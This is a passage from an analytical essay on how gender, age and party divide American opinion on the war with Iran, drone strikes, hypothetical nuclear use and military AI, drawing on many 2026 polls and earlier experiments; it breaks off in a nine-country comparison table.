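Young Americans used to be more willing than older Americans to support a war. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller examined polls on Korea and Vietnam and found that younger adults were more supportive of both wars. Campus protesters did not represent young people as a whole, since they were a minority of students, and students were a minority of the young. The age pattern also counts against a simple theory of self-interest, because young men faced the draft.

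By the 2010s the pattern had reversed. In a 2015 report for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes foreign wars, Trevor Thrall and Erik Goepner found that Millennials, born from about 1980 onward, saw the world as less threatening than older generations did, were more favorable to international cooperation and were less willing to use military force. They attributed part of this to Millennials having grown up during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

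That explanation describes a cohort effect, a difference that stays with a generation for life, rather than an effect of age, which fades as people grow older. Age alone cannot explain the record, because then the young adults of the 1960s would have been doves too. People who were in their twenties in 1968 are now about 80, and they belong to the age group that most supports the war with Iran. They were also relatively hawkish in their twenties, which is consistent with a cohort effect. Still, two wars more than half a century apart are thin evidence, and opinion on both may depend more on the president and party of the day.

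In a review of surveys, Maxey finds no clear evidence that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made the American public as a whole less willing to use force. In 2018, large majorities still favored sending troops to stop a genocide. The wars could still have changed the views of people who were young at the time while the rest of the public returned to its earlier views, but any such cohort effect would have to be modest.

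Part of today's age gap exists because fewer young adults are Republicans, but this can explain only a minority of it. Suppose the Republican share were 15 points lower among Americans aged 18 to 34 than among those over 55, and the Democratic share 15 points higher. At each party's approval rate in Gallup's June poll, that would produce an age gap of about 11 points, a third of the 32 that Gallup found.

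Age differences among Republicans make up much of the rest. Shepard and Daniller found that Republican approval of Trump's handling of the conflict rose with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 60% of those aged 30 to 49, 79% of those aged 50 to 64, and 84% of those 65 and over. The sample of young Republicans is small, but the 35-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is far too large to be sampling error. Democrats of all ages disapproved at about the same rate, though here too there was almost no room for a difference, because 90% of Democrats disapproved.

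Young Republicans also face conflicting pressures from their party and their generation, and in March they split about evenly. In the studies above, they differ from older Republicans more clearly than Republican women differ from Republican men.

Adults under 30 are the least supportive of the war, but many are not convinced that it does harm. In the March Marist survey, 64% of them opposed the action, more than in any other age group, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). The Institute for Global Affairs found that only 15% of Gen Z adults (aged 18 to 29) thought the war was making the United States safer, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over. Another 24% of Gen Z adults said it made no difference and 16% were unsure. That leaves about 45% who thought it was making the country less safe, slightly below the 49% of all adults who thought so. The main difference between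 young and older Americans is that fewer of the young are persuaded the war does any good.

### MAGA supporters and other Republicans

Several pollsters also ask Republicans whether they consider themselves part of MAGA, the "Make America Great Again" movement around Trump. At the start of the war, majorities of both groups supported the strikes. *Polls Show 'MAGA Split' on Iran May Be Inflated* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an NBC poll from early March in which 90% of MAGA Republicans and 54% of other Republicans did so. The "split" in the title is a rumored revolt among Trump's most devoted supporters, and there is no sign of it in the poll.

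Non-MAGA Republicans then turned against the war. In April, more of them called it the right decision than the wrong one, by 18 points, according to YouGov. In July, 51% called it wrong and 31% right. MAGA Republicans hardly moved, and in July 77% still called it right and 5% wrong. About 26% of Republicans said they were not MAGA, but they made up nearly four-fifths of the Republicans who thought the war was a mistake.

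The MAGA and non-MAGA labels are less stable than sex or age. A Republican who becomes disillusioned with Trump over Iran may stop using the MAGA label. The remaining MAGA group would then look steadfast and the non-MAGA group more opposed, even if few people had changed their minds about anything else. Re-interviewing the same people avoids part of this problem. FiftyPlusOne's *What divides MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans on foreign policy?* (2026) describes how YouGov and CBS News did this after the strikes began. Support among the whole public had fallen by ten points, while support among Republicans had risen by one, to 85%. However, the second question was less specific than the first, and the published account did not separate MAGA from non-MAGA Republicans.

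The Reagan Institute (2026) found in June that 76% of MAGA supporters preferred the United States to be more engaged abroad and take the lead, compared with 60% of other Republicans and 55% of Democrats. MAGA supporters had voted for "America First", and many of Trump's allies had campaigned against long foreign wars. Their preference is therefore probably not simply a matter of warlike conviction but a case of following Trump, as the theory of party cues would predict.

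MAGA Republicans and other Republicans were 46 points apart on whether the war was right, but in the same July poll, 48% of each group wanted a deal to end it as soon as possible. Among all Americans the figure was 65%, though it fell to 36% if Iran could keep its enriched uranium.

*Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular* (Hartig, 2026) reports Pew's finding that by the autumn only 33% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of the war. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll described in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* (Lange, 2026), 71% wanted Congress to pass a law ending it. Republicans and those who lean toward them made up 46% of adults in Pew's March sample. If that share held in November, more than a third of them must have wanted such a law, even if every other American did.

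## Did earlier new weapons divide the public in the same way?

Party and age divided Americans over drones and nuclear weapons much as they do over wars, with Republicans and older people more supportive of using both, but the gender gap varied by weapon. In polls from 2012 and 2013, men approved of drone strikes more often than women by 17 to 24 points, roughly double their usual lead of 8 to 10 points on the use of force. In experiments on nuclear weapons, women have been as willing as men to bomb a foreign city, and sometimes more willing.

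### Drones

A military drone is an aircraft flown by a crew on the ground. The United States used drones to fire missiles at suspected militants far from any American battlefield. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites about 574 such strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan between 2002 and 2016 (CNAS 2016). Pew Research Center asked people whether they approved of these strikes against extremists.

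*Big gender gap in global public opinion about use of drones* (Stokes, 2013) describes Pew's spring 2013 survey of 39 countries. Majorities approved of the use of drones in only three: Israel (64%), the United States (61%) and Kenya (56%). In the United States, 70% of men and 53% of women approved, according to a news story reposted as *Drone gender gap* (2013). The gap was wider in Japan, where 41% of men and 10% of women approved, and in Spain, where Souciant's *Drones and Gender* (2013) puts it at 25 points. It reached double digits in six of the eight European Union countries surveyed, and in Australia, Canada, South Korea and Uganda.

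A wide gap did not usually mean that men favored the strikes and women opposed them. In Japan, where the gap was 31 points, only a minority of men and a much smaller minority of women approved. Germany came closer to such a split in Pew's 2012 survey, with 54% of men and 24% of women in favor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The American gap was about as wide in each poll. In that 2012 survey, 74% of men and 51% of women approved, a gap of 23 points. In February 2013, Pew Research Center (2013) found 68% of men and 44% of women in favor, a gap of 24 points, and the global survey a few months later found a gap of 17. Sampling error alone can make the gaps in two polls of about a thousand people each differ by nine points, so the drop from 24 to 17 may not be a real change.

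Stokes reports that in France, Germany and Spain, people on the political right were far more supportive of American drone strikes than those on the left. Government Executive (2012) describes the same division across much of Europe a year earlier. Party cues cannot easily explain it, since Barack Obama, who ordered the strikes, was a Democrat, and European left-wingers had no partisan reason to oppose him. More likely, they disliked the strikes themselves or American military power in general. Pew's results can't separate the two explanations, because respondents in every country were asked about American drones. Japanese or German voters might answer differently about their own armed forces' drones.

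In the United States, drones divided the parties much less than the Iran war has. In February 2013, 68% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats approved of U.S. drone attacks. By May 2015, the gap had grown from 10 points to 22, with 74% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats approving, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Continues to Back U.S. Drone Attacks* (2015). Adults under 30 were the least supportive age group in that poll, with 48% approving, compared with 67% of those aged 50 to 64, according to the Washington Examiner's *Poll*.

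Ceccoli and Bing (2015), in *Explaining Divergent Attitudes Toward Lethal Drone Strikes*, described the drone program as a low-salience issue with considerable agreement between the parties. The theory of party cues would predict that agreement, since the strikes were a Democratic president's policy and Republicans were already inclined to support force against terrorists. But all of these polls date from Obama's presidency, so they cannot show how Democrats would have answered under a Republican. Democratic support for missile strikes on Syria barely changed when Trump replaced Obama, which suggests their answers might have stayed much the same, but the Iran war suggests they might not have. About three-quarters of Republicans already approved of drone strikes, so most of any widening under a Republican president would have had to come from Democrats turning against the strikes.

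Wording also affected the level of support. In February 2013, Pew found 56% in favor. CNAS reports that Gallup found 65% and Fairleigh Dickinson University found 75% in the same month. Fairleigh Dickinson's pollsters described the targets as a "threat to the United States", while Pew's described them as extremists in countries such as Pakistan. The 19-point difference between these two polls was larger than the gap between the parties that month.

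Approval of the strikes barely changed, from 56% in February 2013 to 58% in May 2015. Disapproval rose from 26% to 35%, while the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 7%. If the two polls are comparable, most people who made up their minds in those two years decided against the strikes.

Like the Iran polls, the drone polls suggest that American casualties are not the main reason women support force less often, since a drone puts none of the attacker's soldiers in danger. But soldiers' lives could still affect women's support. Pew's question did not say the strikes would save American lives, so women who would accept violence to protect soldiers did not have that reason to accept it here.

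### Nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers who study public opinion on nuclear use have to ask about hypothetical wars. Polls about past use are a poor substitute. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but by 2015 only 46% called it the right thing to do. Some scholars took the decline as evidence of a "nuclear taboo", a moral barrier strong enough to make nuclear use unthinkable.

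In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tested Americans' aversion to nuclear weapons with an invented news story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. They varied how likely a conventional strike was to destroy the laboratory. When conventional and nuclear strikes were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mostly by their military usefulness.

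*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice President Truman faced. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a scenario in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could either send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in another.

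About 60% approved of the nuclear strike in both versions, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). Even more approved of a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more willing to use the bomb. Women were as willing as men, and in some versions more so. Sagan attributed this to women being more protective of their loved ones, which he argued leads them to oppose war in most polls but to favor the bomb when they must choose between American soldiers and foreign civilians.

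To test Sagan's explanation, researchers had to remove the soldiers from the story and see whether women's support fell. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in autumn 2024 with 2,957 American adults, half of them women and about half of them Republicans. The researchers kept Sagan and Valentino's war but varied the number of Americans expected to die if the ground war continued. One version gave no number and instead described political tension and public opposition to the war. The paper's supplement contains the underlying counts.

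| American deaths expected if the ground war continues | Women for a strike killing 100,000 | Men for the same strike | Women for a strike killing 2 million | Men for the same strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| 100 | 25% | 17% | 32% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 23% | 30% | 18% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 26% | 37% | 28% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 44% | 45% | 27% |
| 40,000 | 54% | 48% | 40% | 33% |

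Each percentage comes from only about a hundred people, so the gap between two neighboring figures has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, and no single row is strong evidence. But women supported the nuclear strike more than men did in all ten comparisons that stated a number of American deaths. In those comparisons combined, 39% of women and 28% of men chose the strike, a gap of 11 points with a margin of error of about 4 points.

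When the story left out the deaths, women's lead in choosing a strike disappeared, and sampling error is unlikely to explain that. Slovic and colleagues say the gap reversed, but 13% of women and 16% of men chose a strike in that version, and a difference that small could be due to chance. However, the researchers ran this version about a month after the others, and besides removing the deaths, it gave respondents a different reason to want the war over.

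Much of women's extra support was weak. When the strike would kill 2 million people, 14% of women and 5% of men slightly preferred it, while 6% of women and 9% of men strongly preferred it. The women who slightly preferred it could probably change their minds more easily than the men who strongly preferred it.

The share choosing the bomb was lower than the 60% in 2015. With 20,000 soldiers at risk, 46% chose the smaller strike and 36% the larger. The drop may reflect differences between the surveys rather than greater reluctance among Americans. Slovic and colleagues asked people which option they preferred, and someone who prefers the ground war may still approve if the president chooses the bomb. Their respondents were also paid volunteers on an online platform, whereas the earlier sample was representative of the country.

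The party gap appeared in every version of the story. Averaged over most versions, 44% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats chose the strike that would kill 100,000, and 39% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats chose the larger one. Slovic and colleagues attribute most of this difference to punitive attitudes, which they measured with eight questions. Among highly punitive people, 47% in each party chose the smaller strike.

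Controlling for punitiveness probably removes too much of what separates the parties. Besides the death penalty, the scale's eight questions covered abortion, gun ownership, closing the southern border and keeping Confederate monuments, and American parties fight elections over all of these. Only 2% of Republicans scored low on the scale, compared with 58% of Democrats, so comparing a highly punitive Democrat with a highly punitive Republican means comparing an unusual Democrat with a typical Republican.

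All of these respondents also had to choose within a war already under way. People can oppose nuclear arsenals in peacetime, as supporters of the nuclear freeze campaign did in the 1980s, and still choose to use the bomb when the alternative is 20,000 dead soldiers. The public may therefore divide differently in polls on building a weapon than in polls on using it in a desperate moment.

### What drones and nuclear weapons predict for military AI

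Both results would make sense if women are more reluctant than men to use force abroad but also more willing to accept violence that protects their own side's soldiers. A question about drone strikes would then bring out only the reluctance, while a question about a nuclear strike that saves thousands of soldiers would also bring out the protectiveness, which in these experiments was strong enough to cancel or reverse the usual gender gap.

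The cases also differ in other ways. In the nuclear story, Iran had sunk an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 sailors, the number of Americans who died at Pearl Harbor, whereas the United States had not declared war on Pakistan or Yemen. Perhaps women have fewer objections to hitting back at an attacker. That probably isn't the full explanation, because in the version without troop deaths Iran had still attacked first, yet women were no longer more supportive than men. But the attack could explain why men weren't clearly more supportive than women in that version, though they were on drones.

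Military AI could resemble either case, since its supporters can present an autonomous weapon as a way to kill enemies at a distance or to keep soldiers out of danger. The two earlier weapons therefore lead to different expectations about how the public will divide over military AI.

| Opinion on military AI | Expected from drones | Expected from the nuclear experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Men's lead when the question leaves out soldiers' lives | About 20 points, twice the usual gap | Little or none |
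| Men's lead when the weapon would save soldiers | Smaller, if protectiveness matters; otherwise still about 20 points | None, or a lead for women, mostly in weak support |
| Republicans' lead over Democrats | 10 to 22 points under a Democratic president, probably more under a Republican | About 20 points, however many soldiers are at risk |
| Age | Adults under 30 about 20 points below those in their fifties and early sixties | Older people more supportive |

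The second row matters most because an experimenter can test it directly by telling randomly chosen respondents that an autonomous weapon would save a stated number of soldiers. If women's support rises much more than men's, the gender gap over military AI comes partly from how pollsters describe the weapon. If the gap stays at 20 points, women's objection concerns something other than casualties on their own side.

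The nuclear experiments also suggest that opinion will depend on the options people are offered. Slovic and colleagues first asked some respondents to choose between the ground war and the bomb that would kill 2 million, and 28% chose the bomb. When the researchers added the smaller bomb as a third option, support for a nuclear strike of either size rose to 40%. One respondent called the smaller bomb "kind of like a bargain." By the same logic, targeting software that waits for an officer's approval should get more support when a pollster lists it beside a fully autonomous weapon than when the pollster asks about it alone.

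Public opinion on drones and nuclear weapons is a limited guide to opinion on autonomous weapons, because a person decides to kill with both earlier weapons. A crew on the ground controls a drone, and a president would have to order a nuclear strike. Some people who heard Pew's phrase "pilotless aircraft" may have imagined a machine acting alone, but most of the argument at the time was about where drone strikes took place and whom they killed. Men and women might object equally to letting a machine decide to kill, in which case the gender gap over autonomous weapons would be narrower than the gap over drones.

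## How wide are the gaps over military AI in the United States?

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, found that Republicans were 36 points more likely than Democrats to support the American military's use of AI to select targets. Men were 13 points more likely than women to support it, and Baby Boomers were 25 points more likely than Gen Z. The party gap is about half as wide as the one over the war with Iran, but wider than the 10 to 22 points that separated the parties on drone strikes under Obama. The gender gap is a little wider than the usual 8 to 10 points on the use of force and narrower than the 17 to 24 points on drones.

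Six other polls in the same four weeks covered military AI. The party gap ranged from zero to 64 points depending on the question, while the gender gap hardly varied.

### Seven polls in four weeks

Most of the pollsters were responding to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and they differed in whom they interviewed and who paid. For Fox News (2026), a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly interviewed voters picked at random from a national voter file. Quinnipiac University (2026) says it calls random telephone numbers and pays for its polls entirely itself. The other pollsters mostly interviewed people online. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,563 adult citizens. Change Research lists no outside client for its survey.

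Three polls came from organizations with a stake in AI policy. ITIF commissioned the Morning Consult survey of February 25. Morning Consult also ran the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that the group's president and a vice president signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Data for Progress (2026) surveyed likely voters, and the campaign group Demand Progress published the results.

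| Poll (2026) | Sample | Answer counted | All | Republicans | Democrats | Men | Women | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | 1,976 adults | Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 35% | 16% | – | – | – | – |
| Data for Progress, March 6–8 | 1,251 likely voters | Government may force AI companies to give the military unrestricted access | 39% | 55% | 27% | 44% | 33% | 39% (under 45) | 38% (45 and over) |
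| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 6–8 | 2,200 adults | Require a human operator to approve lethal force | 72% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| YouGov, March 6–9 | 1,563 adult citizens | AI companies may restrict military use of their tools | 44% | 24% | 64% | – | – | – | – |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | The company decides how the military uses its AI | 42% | – | – | 36% | 48% | – | – |
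| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | 47% | 14% | 78% | – | – | – | – |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Support the military using AI to select targets | 36% | 56% | 20% | 42% | 29% | 24% (Gen Z) | 49% (Baby Boomers) |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Support the military using AI in surveillance | 45% | 61% | 30% | 51% | 39% | 36% (Gen Z) | 53% (Baby Boomers) |
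| Fox News, March 20–23 | 1,001 registered voters | Comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons | 37% | 52% | 27% | 43% | 31% | – | – |
| Fox News, March 20–23 | 1,001 registered voters | A human must make the final decision | 93% | 90% or more | 90% or more | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks a breakdown that the pollster's summary leaves out.

### The gap between men and women

Quinnipiac gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for its 1,397 respondents, although the formula for a simple random sample gives only 2.6. The difference is the design effect, the precision a pollster loses by counting some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the population. In effect, Quinnipiac has the precision of a simple random sample of about 880 people, or 440 men and 440 women. The margin for the gap in support for AI target selection is then

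1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 440 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 440) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 7 and 19 points.

The gap in opposition is smaller. Among women, 55% opposed using AI to select targets, compared with 48% of men, and with a margin of error of nearly 7 points, the true gap could be close to zero. The gaps in support and opposition differ because 15% of women and 10% of men gave no opinion. More women than men were also undecided about the killing of Iran's leaders.

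Fox News recorded almost no undecided voters, and its gender gap was 12 points in both the share who were comfortable and the share who were uncomfortable. Women who would otherwise have given no opinion may lean toward discomfort when an interviewer expects an answer, though the two questions differ too much to be sure. Fox News reports a margin of error of 3 points for its full sample, which is what the simple formula gives. If its design effect were as large as Quinnipiac's, the margin for the gender gap would be between 7 and 8 points, and the 12-point gap would still be clearly above zero.

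The other evidence makes a gap of about this size more credible. Men and women differed by 12 points on Quinnipiac's question about surveillance, 12 on Change Research's question about company control and 11 on the Data for Progress question about forcing companies to cooperate. The gender gap on these five questions stayed between 11 and 13 points, even though the pollsters used different methods and asked about quite different things.

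Party can explain only about 4 of the 13 points here. By the same calculation, party explained about 8 points of Quinnipiac's gender gap on the Iran war.

Men also opposed AI target selection, by 48% to 42%, and 57% of male voters in the Fox News poll were uncomfortable with autonomous weapons. A campaign for restraint can therefore expect more support from women but still has reason to seek support from men.

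Military service makes little difference. Among voters who have served, 45% were comfortable with autonomous weapons and 54% were not. These figures are close to those for all men, and most veterans are men. In Change Research's poll, voters from military families sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 44% to 35%, compared with 47% to 31% among all voters. Education matters even less, with support for AI target selection at 36% among people with a four-year degree and 35% among those without one. By contrast, white graduates and non-graduates were far apart on the Iran war.

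### Republicans, Democrats and independents

Republicans supported using AI to select targets by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Independents opposed it by 56% to 36%, so their level of support was about midway between the parties. Only 27% of both independents and Democrats supported forcing AI companies to give the military unrestricted access.

Republicans are divided over autonomous weapons. About half were comfortable with them, but the share was 58% among MAGA Republicans and 40% among other Republicans. Among Democrats it was 27%, so non-MAGA Republicans were slightly closer to Democrats than to MAGA Republicans. The sample of 1,001 included few non-MAGA Republicans, perhaps around a hundred, so their exact position between the other two groups is uncertain.

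### The age gap

Quinnipiac is the only one of these pollsters to show a large age gap over military AI. Support was 24% in Gen Z, 27% among Millennials, 42% in Generation X, 49% among Baby Boomers and 47% in the Silent Generation, who were born before 1946. The largest increase was between Millennials and Generation X, at about age 45. If Gen Z and Baby Boomers each make up about a fifth of the sample, the 25-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

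That step fits a cohort effect. Adults under 30, the age group least supportive of drone strikes in 2015, were mostly Millennials. By 2026 they were in their thirties and still much less favorable than older adults to using AI to attack targets. The comparison is loose because the weapons differ, and drones and AI may put off the same generation for different reasons.

Data for Progress found no similar age gap. People under 45 and people over 45 were equally willing to let the government force companies to give the military unrestricted access, at 39% and 38%. The younger group was more willing to let it force companies to help analyze citizens' personal data, at 37% to 25%. The under-45 grouping cannot be hiding an age gap, since Gen Z and Millennials gave nearly the same answers on targets. Younger people may object to the military's use of AI without objecting to government pressure on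 AI companies, or younger members of an online panel may differ from the younger people who answer Quinnipiac's calls. The Quinnipiac result is better evidence on military AI itself, because its question was about military AI and its sample was random, but a second poll with the same question would help a great deal.

### How the question changes the party gap

ITIF's survey provides the clearest evidence that wording affects the party gap. Morning Consult asked the same people these questions on the same day, so differences in who was sampled cannot explain why the gaps differ.

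| Answer in the ITIF survey | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death decisions without human oversight | 73% | 77% | 4 |
| Research and develop AI-controlled weapons, even without deploying them | 79% | 72% | 7 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products | 65% | 73% | 8 |
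| Research AI-controlled weapons but do not deploy them | 44% | 54% | 10 |
| Very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement | 49% | 63% | 14 |
| AI companies may restrict how their technology is used | 43% | 58% | 15 |
| Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 35% | 16% | 19 |
| Use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 54% | 28% | 26 |

If each party makes up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on a gap between parties is about 5 points, so the first two rows show no reliable difference. The gap is narrow on questions about what machines can be trusted to do, wider on whether to deploy the weapons, and widest on the government overruling a private company.

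"Research but do not deploy" was the most popular choice in both parties when Morning Consult offered it alongside deployment and no research at all. But some of the people who chose it may want research only for defense, while others may see it as preparation for weapons they expect to need later. When Morning Consult offered only two choices, 48% of Republicans said the country must develop AI weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries and 34% said they should be banned.

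Answers about company limits also depend on the options offered. In a Data for Progress survey from March 6 to 8, 39% of likely voters agreed that the government should be able to force companies to give the military unrestricted access. Over the same three days, Americans for Responsible Innovation's pollster asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Only 12% would require the company to allow those uses, 16% would ban it from doing business in the country, 41% would negotiate limits or safeguards, and 31% were unsure. A person who thinks the government should have the power to force companies may still prefer that it negotiate first.

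Naming a politician produced the widest gap. When Change Research described the dispute as one between Anthropic and Hegseth, 78% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans sided with the company, a gap of 64 points. 62% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats sided with Hegseth. When YouGov described the dispute without making respondents choose between named people, the gap was 40 points. Democrats preferred letting companies restrict military use to letting the military use AI tools any way it wants, by 64% to 10%, while Republicans preferred unrestricted military use by 47% to 24%.

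In the same YouGov poll, views on military AI also varied with people's opinion of AI in general. People who expect AI to have mostly negative effects on society favored company limits by 52% to 18%, while people who expect mostly positive effects were split, with 40% for limits and 45% for free military use. This gap is wide but smaller than the one between the parties.

### The human final decision

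In a Fox News poll, 93% of voters wanted a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, including at least nine in ten in each party and 90% of voters who have served in the military. In ITIF's survey, 79% of adults agreed, including 81% in each party, so support must have been somewhat lower among independents. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 72% supported requiring a human operator's approval.

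Much of this variation comes from whether respondents could say they were unsure. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 15% said they were unsure, and 85% of the rest supported the requirement, which is closer to the Fox News result. Fox News also asked respondents to choose between a human decision and one made by AI systems alone, an extreme option that few people in any party want.

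Many people who accept autonomous weapons also want a human to make the final decision. In the Fox News poll, 37% of voters were comfortable with autonomous weapons and 93% wanted a human final decision. Because those shares total 130%, at least 30% of voters, or about four in five of those comfortable with the weapons, must have given both answers. The answers seem contradictory, since requiring a human decision rules out autonomous weapons, but the pollsters had described the weapons as having "limited or no direct human control at the time of action", and many respondents probably had limited control in mind. Others may not have considered who decides until the interviewer asked.

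The same distinction helps explain the disagreement over targets. Quinnipiac asked about AI that selects targets but did not say whether an officer approves them. Most Republicans evidently support that use and still insist that a person give the order, while most Democrats oppose AI selecting targets at all. The parties therefore agree that a person must decide, but disagree about how much of the work leading up to the decision software should do.

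### Questions with flaws

One item in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation is hard to interpret. The question was whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life, but instead of yes or no, the choices ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Overall, 29% agreed and 57% disagreed. Some who agreed may have meant that a human should make the final decision, which the question also mentions. Only 13% of the same sample opposed requiring human approval for lethal force. Confusion may not explain the whole difference, though, because the question includes the word "ever", and someone can support human approval as a general rule while allowing an exception, such as a ship's automatic defense against incoming missiles.

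The same poll contains better versions of the question. When asked directly whether military policy should require human approval, 73% of respondents said yes, and 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment". The second wording slightly favors the advocacy group's position, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements and this one came without an opposing argument.

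The group's headline claim that three-quarters of Americans support limits on both AI surveillance and autonomous weapons is right about weapons but exaggerated about surveillance. Rocco reports that 76% were concerned about AI surveillance, which isn't the same as supporting limits. When Morning Consult asked about limits on the government's AI surveillance tools, 57% supported them and 25% opposed them.

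The Fox News question on comfort let voters answer only extremely, very, not very or not at all comfortable. A voter who was mildly comfortable with autonomous weapons had no obvious answer and may have chosen "not very", which Fox News counts as uncomfortable. This may inflate the 63% counted as uncomfortable, but it affects the gaps between groups less, unless one group contains more lukewarm supporters than another.

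### Is the party gap new?

These polls cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats differed over military AI in 2018 or 2021. Fox News and Quinnipiac print past results when they repeat a question, and they printed none for their questions on military AI.

The divisions existed before the Anthropic dispute and the war with Iran. Gallup found in 2025 that adults under 40, women and Democrats were more likely to say AI would make national security risks worse, while people aged 65 and over, men and Republicans were more optimistic. In the same survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. In ITIF's survey, taken before the air strikes on Iran and before most people had heard much about the dispute, the parties were already 19 points apart on deploying AI weapons.

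The evidence is mixed on whether the dispute widened the party gap. The gap on letting companies set limits was 15 points in ITIF's survey on February 25 (58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans in favor) and 40 points in YouGov's poll less than two weeks later (64% and 24%), after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The gap on forcing companies to cooperate barely changed. It was 26 points in ITIF's question on emergency laws (54% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in favor) and 28 points in the Data for Progress question of early March (55% and 27%). Both comparisons involve different wordings and samples, so neither is conclusive. If Republicans did follow their leaders, they seem to have done so mainly by withdrawing support from the companies, since just over half already favored forcing them to cooperate.

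Concern about AI in general has grown more among some of the groups that are most doubtful about military AI. In Fox News polls, the share of voters who were extremely or very concerned about AI rose from 56% in 2023 to 63% in December 2025 and 66% in March 2026. The largest increases were among women, voters without a college degree, Democrats and liberals. If this pattern continues, the gaps over military AI could widen even if opinion of the armed forces stays the same.

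Polls since June address military AI only indirectly. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), conducted May 26 to June 3, 75% of adults were extremely or somewhat concerned that China might develop more advanced AI than the United States. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a vast majority wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and worries about AI crossed party lines.

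A July poll from YouGov (2026) suggests that the parties differ more over the military than over AI. In the poll, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 12 points, while the parties were 54 points apart on raising the military budget. The 36-point gap over AI that selects targets lies between the two.

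## Do the same gaps appear in other countries?

Across 28 countries, men support autonomous weapons more often than women do, by about the margin that usually separates American men and women over the use of force. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) found that 26% of men and 17% of women were in favor, in a poll of 20,505 adults. The age gap in recent American polls did not appear in the Ipsos poll, where people under 35 were the least opposed, at 54%, and those aged 50 to 74 the most, at 69%. The party gap is the hardest to compare, because the most detailed international study of military AI did not include a question about party.

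### Six uses in nine countries

For that study, Jungherr and colleagues had the polling company Ipsos survey 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between January 28 and March 2, 2026, mostly before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and before the first strikes on Iran. Ipsos matched each sample to the country's internet users by sex, age and region, and removed 1,629 people who rushed, gave the same answer to every item in a grid or failed attention checks. The remaining respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They also rated statements about AI's benefits to society and about military force.

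| Average rating, 1 to 7 | All six uses | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | AI's benefits | Hawkishness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.37 | 4.94 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.02 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.55 | 4.89 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.25 | 4.80 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 4.27 |
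| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 4.30 |
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.24 | 5.27 |

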